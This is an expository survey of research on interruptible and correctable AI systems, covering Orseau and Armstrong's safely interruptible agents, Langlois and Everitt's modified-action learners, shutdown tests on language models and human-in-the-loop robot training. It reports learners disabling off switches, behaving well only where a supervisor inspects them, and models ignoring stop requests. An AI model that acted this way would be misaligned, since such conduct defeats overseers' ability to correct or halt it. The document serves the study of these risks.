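Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), use the example of a warehouse robot to explain why it might be useful for a system to learn as if interventions did not happen. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it back in, which gives it no reward. The shutdowns are a response to the weather, but they reduce the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

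### Safely interruptible agents

If a shutdown reaches the robot as an event in the world, like the rain, it will learn which of its actions lead there. Orseau and Armstrong instead make the interruption replace the robot's own action for a while. After a history h of actions and observations, the probability of action a is

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Once someone has pressed the stop button, the interruption takes effect with probability θ·I(h). I(h) depends on what has happened so far, and θ is an upper limit that the designer builds into the robot. The robot follows π_INT during an interruption, for instance by standing still, and its ordinary policy π the rest of the time.

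A policy is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, its choices become as good as the best choices for a world without interruptions, even though the robot learned them while people were interrupting it. A robot with such a policy plans as if nobody will press its stop button, so it gains nothing by hiding the button or by getting someone to press it.

The definition covers any rule for when to interrupt and any behaviour during the interruption. The overseer can therefore be careless, or borrow the robot for an unrelated job, without teaching it a bad habit. The designer doesn't need a model of the overseer, and the robot doesn't need to be unsure what the overseer wants. In the off-switch game, that uncertainty is the robot's reason for accepting a shutdown.

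Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment can be safely interruptible. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist being shut down. Some researchers had argued that a very intelligent agent would resist because a shutdown lowers its expected reward.

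Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's data would be simpler, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose half the trips outside would earn 1, the other half would end in an accident worth −1, and the overseer stops the robot just before each accident. Without an overseer, going outside would average 0. Once the designer deletes the interrupted trips, it appears to be worth 1, so the robot would keep going out and needing rescue.

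To learn what would happen without interruptions, the robot must sometimes act without them. The guarantee therefore requires θ to start below 1 and approach it gradually, so the stop button must sometimes fail. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, at least 7% of presses would still have no effect, which would be unacceptable for a robot at the edge of a cliff. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) mentions another proposal, which is to continue the episode in simulation after an interruption. The robot could then find out, without causing any damage, what would have happened.

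### Which action the learner counts

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory to other cases in which the action that happens differs from the one the system chose. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with one more function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the system's policy is π. This function can describe an overseer who overrides single actions, a worn-out motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the system act.

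A learner could avoid such modifications in two ways. It could move to states where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch. It could also change its policy so that it doesn't trigger them, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. Whether it learns to do either depends on how it calculates the value of its actions.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the Q-value of each action from experience. Suppose action a happens in state s, earns a reward r and leads to state s′. The update is

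Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α sets the size of the adjustment and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Only the estimate for the action that happened changes. If an overseer turns "carry" into "stop", the lost reward counts against stopping, and the estimate for carrying stays the same.

The maximum leaves out future overrides as well. In the warehouse, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. If we ignore discounting and later trips, Q-learning gives going outside a value of max(1, 0) = 1, however often it rains. This is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes outside.

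Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses a single next action instead of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Langlois and Everitt note that a′ can mean two things once someone can override the system. In *empirical Sarsa*, it is the action that actually happens next, which is "carry" on dry days and "stop" on wet ones, so going outside is worth 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. In *virtual Sarsa*, a′ comes from the robot's own policy, whether or not the overseer lets it happen, so going outside is worth 1 again. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed the same change to make Sarsa safely interruptible.

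Empirical Sarsa still ignores an override of the action it is choosing now. If the robot is already outside, it values carrying the box at 1 and tries to do so, because the shutdowns have counted only against the value of stopping.

Direct reward search, by contrast, tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most total reward, as evolution strategies do. An override that lowers the total counts against the policy that led to it, whichever action was responsible. The search therefore accounts for all overrides, including any the system could prevent by changing its present choice.

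Langlois and Everitt proved that these differences hold generally. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided every action happens infinitely often in every state. Empirical Sarsa learns the true value of each action given future overrides, although in some problems no policy is stable under its rule. A policy achieves the aim of direct search only if it is the best policy given the overrides. The convergence proofs cover learners that store a separate number for each combination of state and action, not neural networks.

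### A supervisor who checks in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a problem with three states. The learner first chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in simulation, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In either place it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Real task | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2 | 0 |
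| Exploiting the flaw | 3 | 1 |
| Aborting | −3 | −3 |

When the learner enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task.

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor aborted the task. Their expected return was 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learned that the real task would be aborted and chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Its expected return was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. A learner that chose the real task and always worked honestly would have averaged 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Direct search got the highest return by behaving well only where the supervisor checked.

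Q-learning began by working honestly, then switched to a policy that earned far less. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer, while a learner that adapts to the overseer can hide it.

This is a good argument if someone then repairs the reward. Until then, the supervisor has to abort the real task every time, and if the supervisor left, the learner would go back to exploiting the flaw. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming that the designer got the reward right, so that the best policy without interruptions is also the one people want.

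### Off switches and whisky

Two small grid worlds from Leike and colleagues show another problem with ignoring overrides. In the first, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. The shorter path crosses a cell where the robot has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends. The longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues wanted a robot that would "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", which means it would not press the button.

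In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the robot's later moves random. Langlois and Everitt used slightly changed versions of both worlds and found the following:

| Learner | Overrides it takes into account | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | none | no | yes |
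| Empirical Sarsa | later ones | yes | no |
| Direct search | all | yes | no |

No learner did the right thing in both worlds, because these algorithms treat an overseer who replaces the robot's moves the same way as a drink that scrambles them. A robot that ignores the overseer's interventions will also ignore damage it does to itself.

The designer can separate the two cases by choosing what to record. If the robot's data contain the move it chose while drunk, and not the random move that followed, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the whisky. A designer can therefore lose the protection by accident. Leike and colleagues note that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions when the overseer overrides its actions, as opposed to forcing it to stay in the same cell.

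The designer must therefore decide in advance which events are interventions. This is easy for a stop button but harder for a person who pushes a robot's arm, because the push might be a correction or an accident. The remedy also fails if the modification depends on more than the robot's policy in its current state, as it did with the supervisor who ran the policy in simulation.

### The lesson in the correction

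The main objection to this view is that it discards what a correction could teach. The warehouse robot can do without that information because it gets a separate reward that already describes the job. The arm in the mug example never receives its score, so if it ignores pushes, it has nothing to learn from.

Suppose again that a push takes only 1 point from the person, so they also push when the arm takes the middle path. An arm that learns from the first push earns 8 points in the first round and 10 in the second, while an arm that ignores it takes the middle path again, needs another push and earns 8 both times. Over ten rounds, the first arm would earn 98 points with one push, and the second would earn 80 with ten.

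Defenders of this view can reply that the arm itself doesn't have to learn while it works. The designer can record the pushes and use them later, through a separate channel, to update the arm's estimate of what the person wants. If this happens between the two rounds, the arm earns 18, as much as one that learns on the spot. If it happens only at the end of the day, the person has to keep pushing until then. But someone can check the record first and throw out the accidental pushes, and during the day the arm has no reason to seek or avoid being pushed.

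With frequent updates, this approach comes close to the QMDP robot of Losey and colleagues, which learns from every push but ignores future pushes when it plans. Unlike with that robot, people here use a separate channel to decide when the system learns and from which corrections.

The separate channel can bring back the original problem if the system's plans extend to the updates themselves. An arm that expects today's pushes to change its goals tomorrow might try to influence what goes into the record. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to prevent this by rebuilding the system's goal. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them. The reward for the first is the value the action would have under the original goal. The reward for the second is the same value plus a small bonus δ:

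R(accept) = R(reject) + δ

The system considers only this immediate reward, so it always does better by accepting. Suppose the direct route to its goal is worth 10, and a detour to block the update channel is worth 9. With the bonus, these become 10 + δ and 9 + δ, so the system takes the direct route and leaves the channel open. The values 10 and 9 already include the planning for the original goal, so the system can still act sensibly over the long term.

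### Handing back control

A system whose goals give interventions no weight may still need a record that they happened. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that flies to a destination among other aircraft. The drone sees only part of the traffic, so its neural network keeps a memory of what it has seen. Occasionally a supervisor takes over the steering and then hands it back.

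The standard drone received no signal that someone else had been steering. Conrad and colleagues compared each interrupted flight with an otherwise identical uninterrupted one. In 15% of the pairs, the interrupted drone crashed after it regained control and the other did not. When the drone also received its own last proposed action and a signal that the supervisor had replaced it, the share fell to between 4% and 6%, depending on the design. In a small test with a human operator, the standard drone failed only when interrupted in about 65% of pairs, compared with 21 to 25% for the drones that received the signal.

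The drone's memory caused part of the problem. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown the same route undisturbed, the second drone's collision rate rose too. Erasing the memory when control was handed back made the problem worse, because the drone also lost its information about the traffic.

The drone's training method only partly removes the influence of interventions on learning. While the supervisor steers, the drone's proposed actions get no credit or blame for the results. But its value estimates still come from what actually happened, so they include the effects of future takeovers, as in empirical Sarsa. In principle, a drone trained this way could learn to avoid places where supervisors tend to step in. The training gave it little chance to do so, because a random schedule fixed the takeovers before each flight.

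Planned interruptions raise a similar issue. If an operator stops a robot at two o'clock every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it won't if it plans as though the stop will never come. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that handling planned interruptions "may require a completely different solution".

### Tests in large models

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of whether a large language model trained to ignore overrides seeks or avoids them. The theory also gives little basis for predicting the result. Developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions according to the reward that follows. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could be made safely interruptible.

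Langlois and Everitt tried one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The more strongly the policy favoured an action, the less often that action happened. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. Direct search learned to favour the action worth −1, which made the others happen more often, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54. Its behaviour matched that of none of the other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

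The closest experiment with language models uses a special reward instead of ignoring overrides. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) penalised models for repeatedly choosing courses of events of the same length, to make them indifferent to when a shutdown comes. The models then faced a new situation in which they could give something up to influence its timing. The paper reports that the training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is a large reduction, but the models were still not indifferent to the timing.

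Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this kind of neutrality makes systems less useful. In one example, an agent can press a button to extend a short game and collect a second coin. A neutral agent ends the game early half the time, however many coins a longer game would bring. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length.

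Other recent tests measure obedience. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding tasks and gave seven large models a way to check whether the requests were genuine. Depending on the set of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, and some carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. These results show how models respond to stop requests, but not what they would learn from training in which people often stopped them.

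*The Oversight Game* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to take oversight into account rather than ignore it. The model learned to choose between acting and asking, while a second model learned when to trust it and when to oversee it.

Developers also face a roughly similar choice when a language model's answer is cut off at a length limit during training. They often penalise these unfinished answers, but *DAPO* (2025) points out that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. One alternative is to leave the unfinished answers out of the update, so that training does not directly discourage the model from reaching the limit. Unlike an overseer, though, the limit is a fixed rule and does not judge the answer.

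*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that when unfinished answers were left out of training, models wrote longer answers, which grew towards the length limit. A long answer could still earn a reward if it finished within the limit, and it was not penalised if it didn't. This resembles the bias that Orseau and Armstrong expected from deleting interrupted histories. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving out unfinished answers helped when the limit was short. At the longest limit, a model that trained on them did better and wrote more concisely.

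Leaving out interrupted work can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers reached the length limit. Ignoring them removed most of the data, and the model stopped improving. The remedy was to raise the limit so that they could finish.

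## Does a learner come to rely on being corrected?

A planner can come to rely on its overseer by calculating that the overseer will probably fix its mistakes. But a system that makes no predictions about people can end up making the same choices, because an attempt that someone rescued looks like a success in its records.

### How a rescue rewards the mistake before it

Suppose a robot is learning to plug a cable into a socket. It gets a reward of 1 when the plug goes in and 0 at every other step, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it grips the plug poorly, the plug reaches the socket crooked and the robot can't insert it. A person then takes over, straightens the plug and pushes it in.

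The careless attempt has three steps: the robot grips the plug, the robot carries it to the socket, and the person inserts it. As each step ends, the robot sets its estimate for that step to the reward it received plus 0.9 times its current estimate for the next step. All the estimates start at 0.

| After attempt | Careless grip | Carrying the crooked plug | Insertion by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
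| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Credit for the success moves back one step per attempt until it reaches the careless grip. A careful grip lets the robot finish alone but takes one step longer, so it is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot therefore comes to prefer the careless grip, although nothing in its program represents the person. Without the person, the careless grip would be worth 0.

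The robot prefers the careless grip only while the person keeps rescuing it. If the person steps in on a fraction w of the careless attempts, the careless grip is worth 0.81w on average, which is more than 0.73 only if w is above nine tenths. An overseer who lets some attempts fail therefore gives the robot a reason to be careful. Allowing failures is easy when the task is putting a plug in a socket, but a safety driver can't let the car crash.

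The same problem came up in practice with HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms on jobs such as assembling a computer motherboard or an IKEA shelf. A person watches the arm practise and can take over with a 3D mouse. The arm gets a reward when an image classifier judges the job complete, even if the person completed it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn trainers against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success. They found that this makes the system overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. They gave long interventions themselves while the arm could do little alone, so they seem to be advising only against making a habit of it.

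HIL-SERL should limit this problem because its updates differ from those in the plug example. Like virtual Sarsa, they use the value of the action the robot itself would take next, rather than the value of the action actually taken. If the robot kept a separate value estimate for every action, the person's success would raise only the estimate for straightening the plug. The estimate for the careless grip would not rise until the robot had learned to straighten the plug itself, and by then the higher estimate would be accurate. But a neural network also raises its estimates for similar actions, including some that would fail. If the person always takes over at the socket, the robot never experiences the failures that would bring those estimates down.

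### Crediting the rescue on purpose

Some designers want a rescue to raise the value of everything that led to it, because the robot then learns faster from each intervention. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) train their value estimates on the total reward that followed each recorded action. In the plug example, the careless grip would get its value of 0.81 after a single attempt. The robot then compares the action it would take with a recorded one and learns to copy whichever has the higher value.

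The robots learned to work without help, even though this ought to encourage reliance. In two simulated assembly tasks, the best version succeeded in 99% of tests without human help after less than half an hour of training. On a real arm picking up and inserting a USB plug, it reached 99% in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%.

Discounting may explain why the extra credit did so little harm, since taking over usually delays success and a later success is worth less. If the person in the plug example needed two more steps to get control of the arm, the careless grip would be worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the robot would choose the careful one. A rescue therefore encourages mistakes mainly when it is quick or when doing the job properly is slow.

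### Taking the credit back

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove the undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, starts by locating the mistake. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed, and it marks the stretch before a takeover in which progress went backwards. PACT then compares the value of the robot's proposed action at the takeover with the value of what the person did:

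A = max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_person), 0)

If A is above 0, the estimated value is higher for an action that the person has just rejected. PACT subtracts a share of A from the training target for each action in the marked stretch, ranging from about 5% for the first action to all of A for the last, since an early action is less likely to have caused the takeover. For example, if the robot's action has a value of 0.8 and the person's 0.6, the last target falls by 0.2 and the first by 0.01.

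The deduction applies only when the network's estimates are in the wrong order. If its estimate for the person's insertion of the plug is already higher than for the robot's own attempt, A is 0 and the careless grip keeps all its credit. Liu and colleagues say the correction is better suited to reducing general overestimation than to setting precise values.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT nevertheless raised average success from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%, and cut the share of training steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also trains the robot to move towards the person's action and away from its own, so the deduction was not the only change. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60% without the deduction, and to 80% without the other change.

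Liu and colleagues also checked the estimates against the discounted rewards that followed. In the marked stretches, HIL-SERL's estimates were too high by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the task, and PACT's were too low by 0.04 to 0.15. But a person had rescued these attempts, so the rewards include the disputed credit for the rescue. Compared with what the robot would have earned alone, HIL-SERL's estimates were probably even further off, and PACT's may not have been too low.

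*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't wait for the estimates to be in the wrong order. It lowers the value of up to ten of the robot's actions leading up to each takeover. Training pushes each action's value below that of a *reference action* by at least the value lost in one time step. The reference action comes from a separate learner trained on successful human control.

The separate learner is also protected from the rescue problem. When a person rescues an attempt, the learner's successful examples include the part the person controlled but not the robot's earlier mistakes. People can mark a situation as beyond recovery, and the system then values it as one from which the robot never succeeds.

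The arm acts ten times a second, so a penalty on the last ten actions covers only the second before a takeover. A careless grip five seconds before the takeover would not be penalized directly. On a two-cable routing task, removing all of the method's value shaping cut unaided success from 95.0% to 46.7%. This removed both the penalty and the guidance drawn from successful human control, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from withholding credit for rescues.

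*ROVE* (2026) describes a simpler approach for humanoid robots, which changes the reward itself. The robot loses 1 point per step and 500 if it fails alone. If a person takes over, it also loses 500 when the person starts to make steady progress. Everything before that moment is then valued about as low as a failure, while the recovery afterwards keeps its value. In the plug example, where success is worth 1, a penalty of just over 0.1 at the rescue would be enough to make the careful grip the better choice.

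This resembles RLIF's penalty on takeovers, but the robot also has a task to complete, so it can't do well just by keeping people from stepping in.

### The last round with the mug

A planner can come to rely on correction without ever being rewarded for a mistake, because it can work out in advance that someone will help. The mug example gives a way to detect this. Suppose one round is left and the arm still assigns a probability of one half to each of the person's two possible preferences. The arm will have no later round in which to use what it learns from a push, so the push can help only by repairing the path.

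As before, the high path then averages 8 if the arm ignores the person's effort and 6 if it counts that effort, while the middle path averages 7. So only an arm that ignores the effort takes the high path and leaves the person to correct the path if necessary.

If the arm puts a price of c on each push, the high path is worth 8 − c/2. This equals 7 when c is 2, which is where the choice switches. With two rounds left, the switch comes at a much higher price:

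| Price of a push | High or low path, one round left | Middle path, one round left | High or low path, two rounds left | Middle path, two rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 14 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

When the penalty for a push is between 2 and 8, the arm commits to the high or low path if it can use the answer in another round, and otherwise takes the middle path. This is probing, because the arm accepts a push only for the information. Below 2, it commits even in the last round, which only reliance can explain. The designer doesn't need an exact penalty in this example, because the true effort is 4 and the arm's choices start to change only at about half or double that.

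An arm that ignores effort also gains nothing from caution. With one round left, it values the better of the high and low paths at 8 or more, however unsure it is, so it never takes the middle path.

Another check is to vary the probability w that the person is present to help. The arm that ignores effort values the high path at 5 + 3w, which is more than 7 only when w is above two thirds. If an arm with one round left takes the high path when the person is present and the middle path when alone, it is relying on the repair.

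Designers don't always include a penalty for human corrections, and AssistanceZero's reward had none. Losey and colleagues' robot doesn't need an accurate penalty to avoid planning to rely on corrections, because it plans as if nobody will push it. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) state their aim as the task reward minus a fixed amount for every step at which a person intervenes. In practice, their system saves human effort mainly by having a program make many of the corrections.

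### Whether the need for help fades

HIL-SERL's results suggest that its robots did not come to rely on rescues, since a robot that did would keep needing them or do badly once they stopped. Luo, Xu and colleagues report 100% success on every task, over 100 trials each except for the complete shelf assembly, which had ten. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. In the training records they show, the share of steps under human control fell to 0 as success rose to 100%, so by the end the robots were succeeding on their own.

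The robots did need corrections to learn. When Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a pair of arms to assemble a car dashboard without corrections, the arms never succeeded, even with ten times the usual number of demonstrations. With corrections during training, the arms succeeded every time and no longer needed help to do the task.

The trainers' behaviour probably helped. They intervened less as the robots improved, and found that learning was faster when they corrected specific mistakes and otherwise let the robots explore. In the plug example, this would make a rescue less likely and show that the careless grip was a mistake. The robots also learned from the trainers' actions, so they could make some of the repairs themselves.

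Success during training can be misleading when people are helping. Luo, Xu and colleagues note that the training record of HG-DAgger, which they used for comparison, probably overstates what the robot could do on its own, because people intervened often and their interventions led to successes.

The tests of ReF-HIL avoid this problem by measuring the final policies without human help. Over 60 attempts per task, its robots succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time, while HIL-SERL succeeded at most 16.7% of the time and failed every attempt on two of the five tasks.

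That contrasts sharply with HIL-SERL's original results, but it doesn't prove that its robots had come to rely on correction. A robot may also fail alone because it hasn't learned the task yet. ReF-HIL needed only 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success, and HIL-SERL may have needed longer than the comparison allowed. The robots, tasks and trainers were also different. High success without help is still good evidence against reliance.

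### Who makes the corrections

The number of human interventions can also fall because of a change in who decides to intervene. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), one operator can look after several robots because a failure detector alerts them when a robot needs help. The detector compares the robot's attempt so far with successful demonstrations and raises the alarm if it is too far from all of them. The robot then backs up to a point before things went wrong, and the operator puts the objects back and takes over from there.

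The robots learn by imitation, so they have no value estimates that a rescue could inflate. Over three rounds of work, with further training between rounds, their success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points and the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 points. An earlier method, Sirius, which needs someone to watch the whole time, reduced the intervention rate by 8.8 points.

These trials took place with people on call, so they are weaker evidence about what the robots could do alone. The number of interventions also depends on the detector, which caught about 78% of failures in one comparison on a mug-hanging task. When the detector misses a failure, the robot doesn't get the help it needed, and the measured intervention rate is too low. Because the success rate also rose, missed failures probably don't explain the whole improvement.

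Deng and colleagues go a step further and have a program make corrections as well as decide when they are needed. It follows an estimate V of the robot's progress, which runs from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk score from the last eight changes in V:

R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ(0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change i steps ago, so the most recent changes count most. The score rises when progress stays below 0.005 per step, and the factor 1 − V makes the program less likely to intervene near the end of a task. When the score is high enough, the program finds a similar situation in its records, picks a more promising state that a robot reached from there, and steers towards it. A person can still take over if this fails.

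Rescues could also distort the progress estimate, which learns from successful attempts on the assumption that progress rises evenly from start to finish. If a person rescued some of those attempts, the estimate will learn to rise even during the mistakes, and the program may fail to detect them the next time.

In tests on five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL, which saved them work. Average success over 20 attempts per task was 88%, compared with 81%. But the 14.6% leaves out the recovery program's own corrections, and the design allows the program to keep making them after training. The robot may therefore still depend on being corrected, even if a program makes the corrections. To find out, Deng and colleagues would have to measure how often the robot succeeds without help from either a person or the recovery program.

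Even that would measure only how well the robot copes alone. A direct test of reliance would give the robot the same task with and without help available, and compare its choices before any correction. The robots in these experiments work mainly from camera images and readings from their own arms, so they may have no way to tell whether anyone is ready to help. A robot that can't tell would grip the plug the same way in both cases, and its reliance would show only when nobody came to help. A system that can tell when it has an overseer could be careful only when it is alone, so a good score on an unattended test would not rule out reliance.

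## Does a learner provoke corrections?

A robot that relies on its overseer makes a mistake because someone will repair it. It may also make a mistake to get the correction, which gives it information and can bring a reward if the overseer praises it for responding well. A robot that learns its goal from corrections might even provoke those that leave it with an easier goal.

### Cars that test other drivers

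Drivers often provoke each other to get information. Someone who wants to change lanes may edge towards the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a self-driving car the same ability.

The car doesn't know whether the person in the other car is attentive or distracted. It keeps a belief b about this and updates it by Bayes' rule after each thing the person does. Before choosing a manoeuvre, it predicts how each kind of driver would respond. Its reward at each step is

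r = H(b) − H(b′) + λ·r_goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when both possibilities are equally likely and zero when the car is certain. b′ is the car's belief after the person responds. The first part of the formula therefore rewards the car for what it learns, the last part rewards it for driving well and avoiding collisions, and λ sets the balance between them. The car favours manoeuvres that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to very differently.

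The planner found such manoeuvres without hand-written rules for them. The car nudged into a neighbour's lane, braked in front of the car behind it and inched forward at an intersection. Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car estimated their attention more accurately than a car that only observed them. If a driver was distracted, the probing car returned to its own lane, braked less or backed away from the intersection.

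This study shows that a car can learn more by provoking people, but it did not test whether people mind. The drivers were also protecting themselves, not correcting the car. Sadigh and colleagues point out that people might not react well to being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive. But they expect the method to work for a robot that helps someone reach a goal. The robot would commit to one goal to see whether the person objects, as the full planner does when it takes the high path in the mug example.

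### Information without a bonus

A bonus for information can make a system provoke people for no purpose. Suppose the designer of the mug-carrying arm adds a bonus of w for finding out which path the person wants. In the last round, the high path is then worth 6 + w on average and the middle path 7. Any bonus above 1 makes the arm take the high path, although it will never use what it learns.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) describes a planner that needs no such bonus. It builds a tree of possible futures, which for the first few steps branches according to what the other driver might want and do. Each branch includes the belief the car would hold after seeing what the driver did. After that, the tree stops branching and the car plans with the belief it has reached, which keeps the calculation manageable. The planner chooses the actions with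 the lowest average cost across the tree, so a revealing manoeuvre does well only if the information leads to better decisions later.

Hu and Fisac compared it with four other planners in a simulation where a car tries to overtake another, whose driver may be distracted and may prefer either lane. One planner received an information bonus like that of Sadigh and colleagues. The other three did not plan to learn: one used a tree but left future learning out of it, one used certainty equivalence, and one inferred the other driver's strategy and adapted to it. They ran each planner 100 times in each of several settings, which varied such things as the penalty for coming close to a collision.

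Their planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at the least cautious setting. The planner with the information bonus also had a low collision rate, but its driving cost was consistently higher. Both balanced safety and performance better than the planners that did not plan to learn.

Two of the runs show how the information helped. In one, the other driver's preferred lane changed partway through. Hu and Fisac's car had approached along the centre of the road, which helped it detect the driver's preference, and it turned away in time. The three cars that did not plan to learn all collided. In the other run, Hu and Fisac's car overtook in 6 seconds, while the car that adapted to the driver's inferred strategy stayed behind for the full 10 seconds, although the driver was willing to make room.

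The simulated drivers followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, so its predictions were probably better than they would be for real people. The planner penalized collisions heavily but did not rule them out, and a collision rate anywhere near 15% would be unacceptable on a road. It also took about half a second to plan each 0.2-second step, and about 4 seconds when it had three people to predict. Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that probing can emerge from an objective with no term for information.

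### The price of a question

The arm in the mug example can get information only by provoking a response. Suppose it could instead ask which path the person wants before the first round, losing k points for the interruption. It would then take the right path twice and score 20 − k. Committing to the high or low path averages 16, so asking is better if k is below 4.

The threshold is 4 because guessing loses 4 on average. Half the guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess lowers the value of the first round from 10 to 2. More rounds don't change the threshold, since the arm has the answer after the first round either way. But the threshold falls as the arm's best guess becomes more likely to be right. If that probability is p, guessing loses 8(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.75, asking is worthwhile only if it loses less than 2.

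An arm that ignores the person's effort asks too rarely, because it values a wrong guess at 6 instead of 2:

| Price of the question | Ask first | Commit to a path, counting effort | Commit to a path, ignoring effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 18 |

When answering a question takes 3 units of effort, an arm whose objective includes the overseer's effort asks the question, while an arm whose objective leaves it out provokes a push. The designer can therefore reduce provocation by making questions easy to answer and by including the effort of a push in the arm's objective.

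Questions don't always replace corrections, because the person may not know the answer yet or may not be there to ask. But when the arm can easily ask a question that the person can answer, it has no reason to provoke a push if it only needs information. If it still makes mistakes on purpose, especially after it has learned the answer, it must be gaining something besides information from the corrections.

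### Praise for returning to the path

A learner that provokes corrections might be gaining praise. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to its house without entering the garden. The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are garden, so the correct route goes up twice and then right twice.

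After each move, people chose a response on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. Scolding was −0.5, doing nothing was 0 and praise was +0.5. Suppose the owner praises every correct move and scolds every step into the garden. Instead of entering the house, the dog can turn down from the path, cross two garden tiles and return to the start. Leaving the garden is a correct move, so it earns praise too. The whole loop has four praised moves and two scolded ones:

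4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

A dog that wants as much reward as possible would go around the loop before entering the house, and would do it again if it had time.

People did create such loops. In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 separate moves by different dogs, and their responses around this loop added up to +1.20 on average. In a further analysis of the data, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that 36 of the 39 had created at least one profitable loop, even judged by what they themselves thought a dog would prefer.

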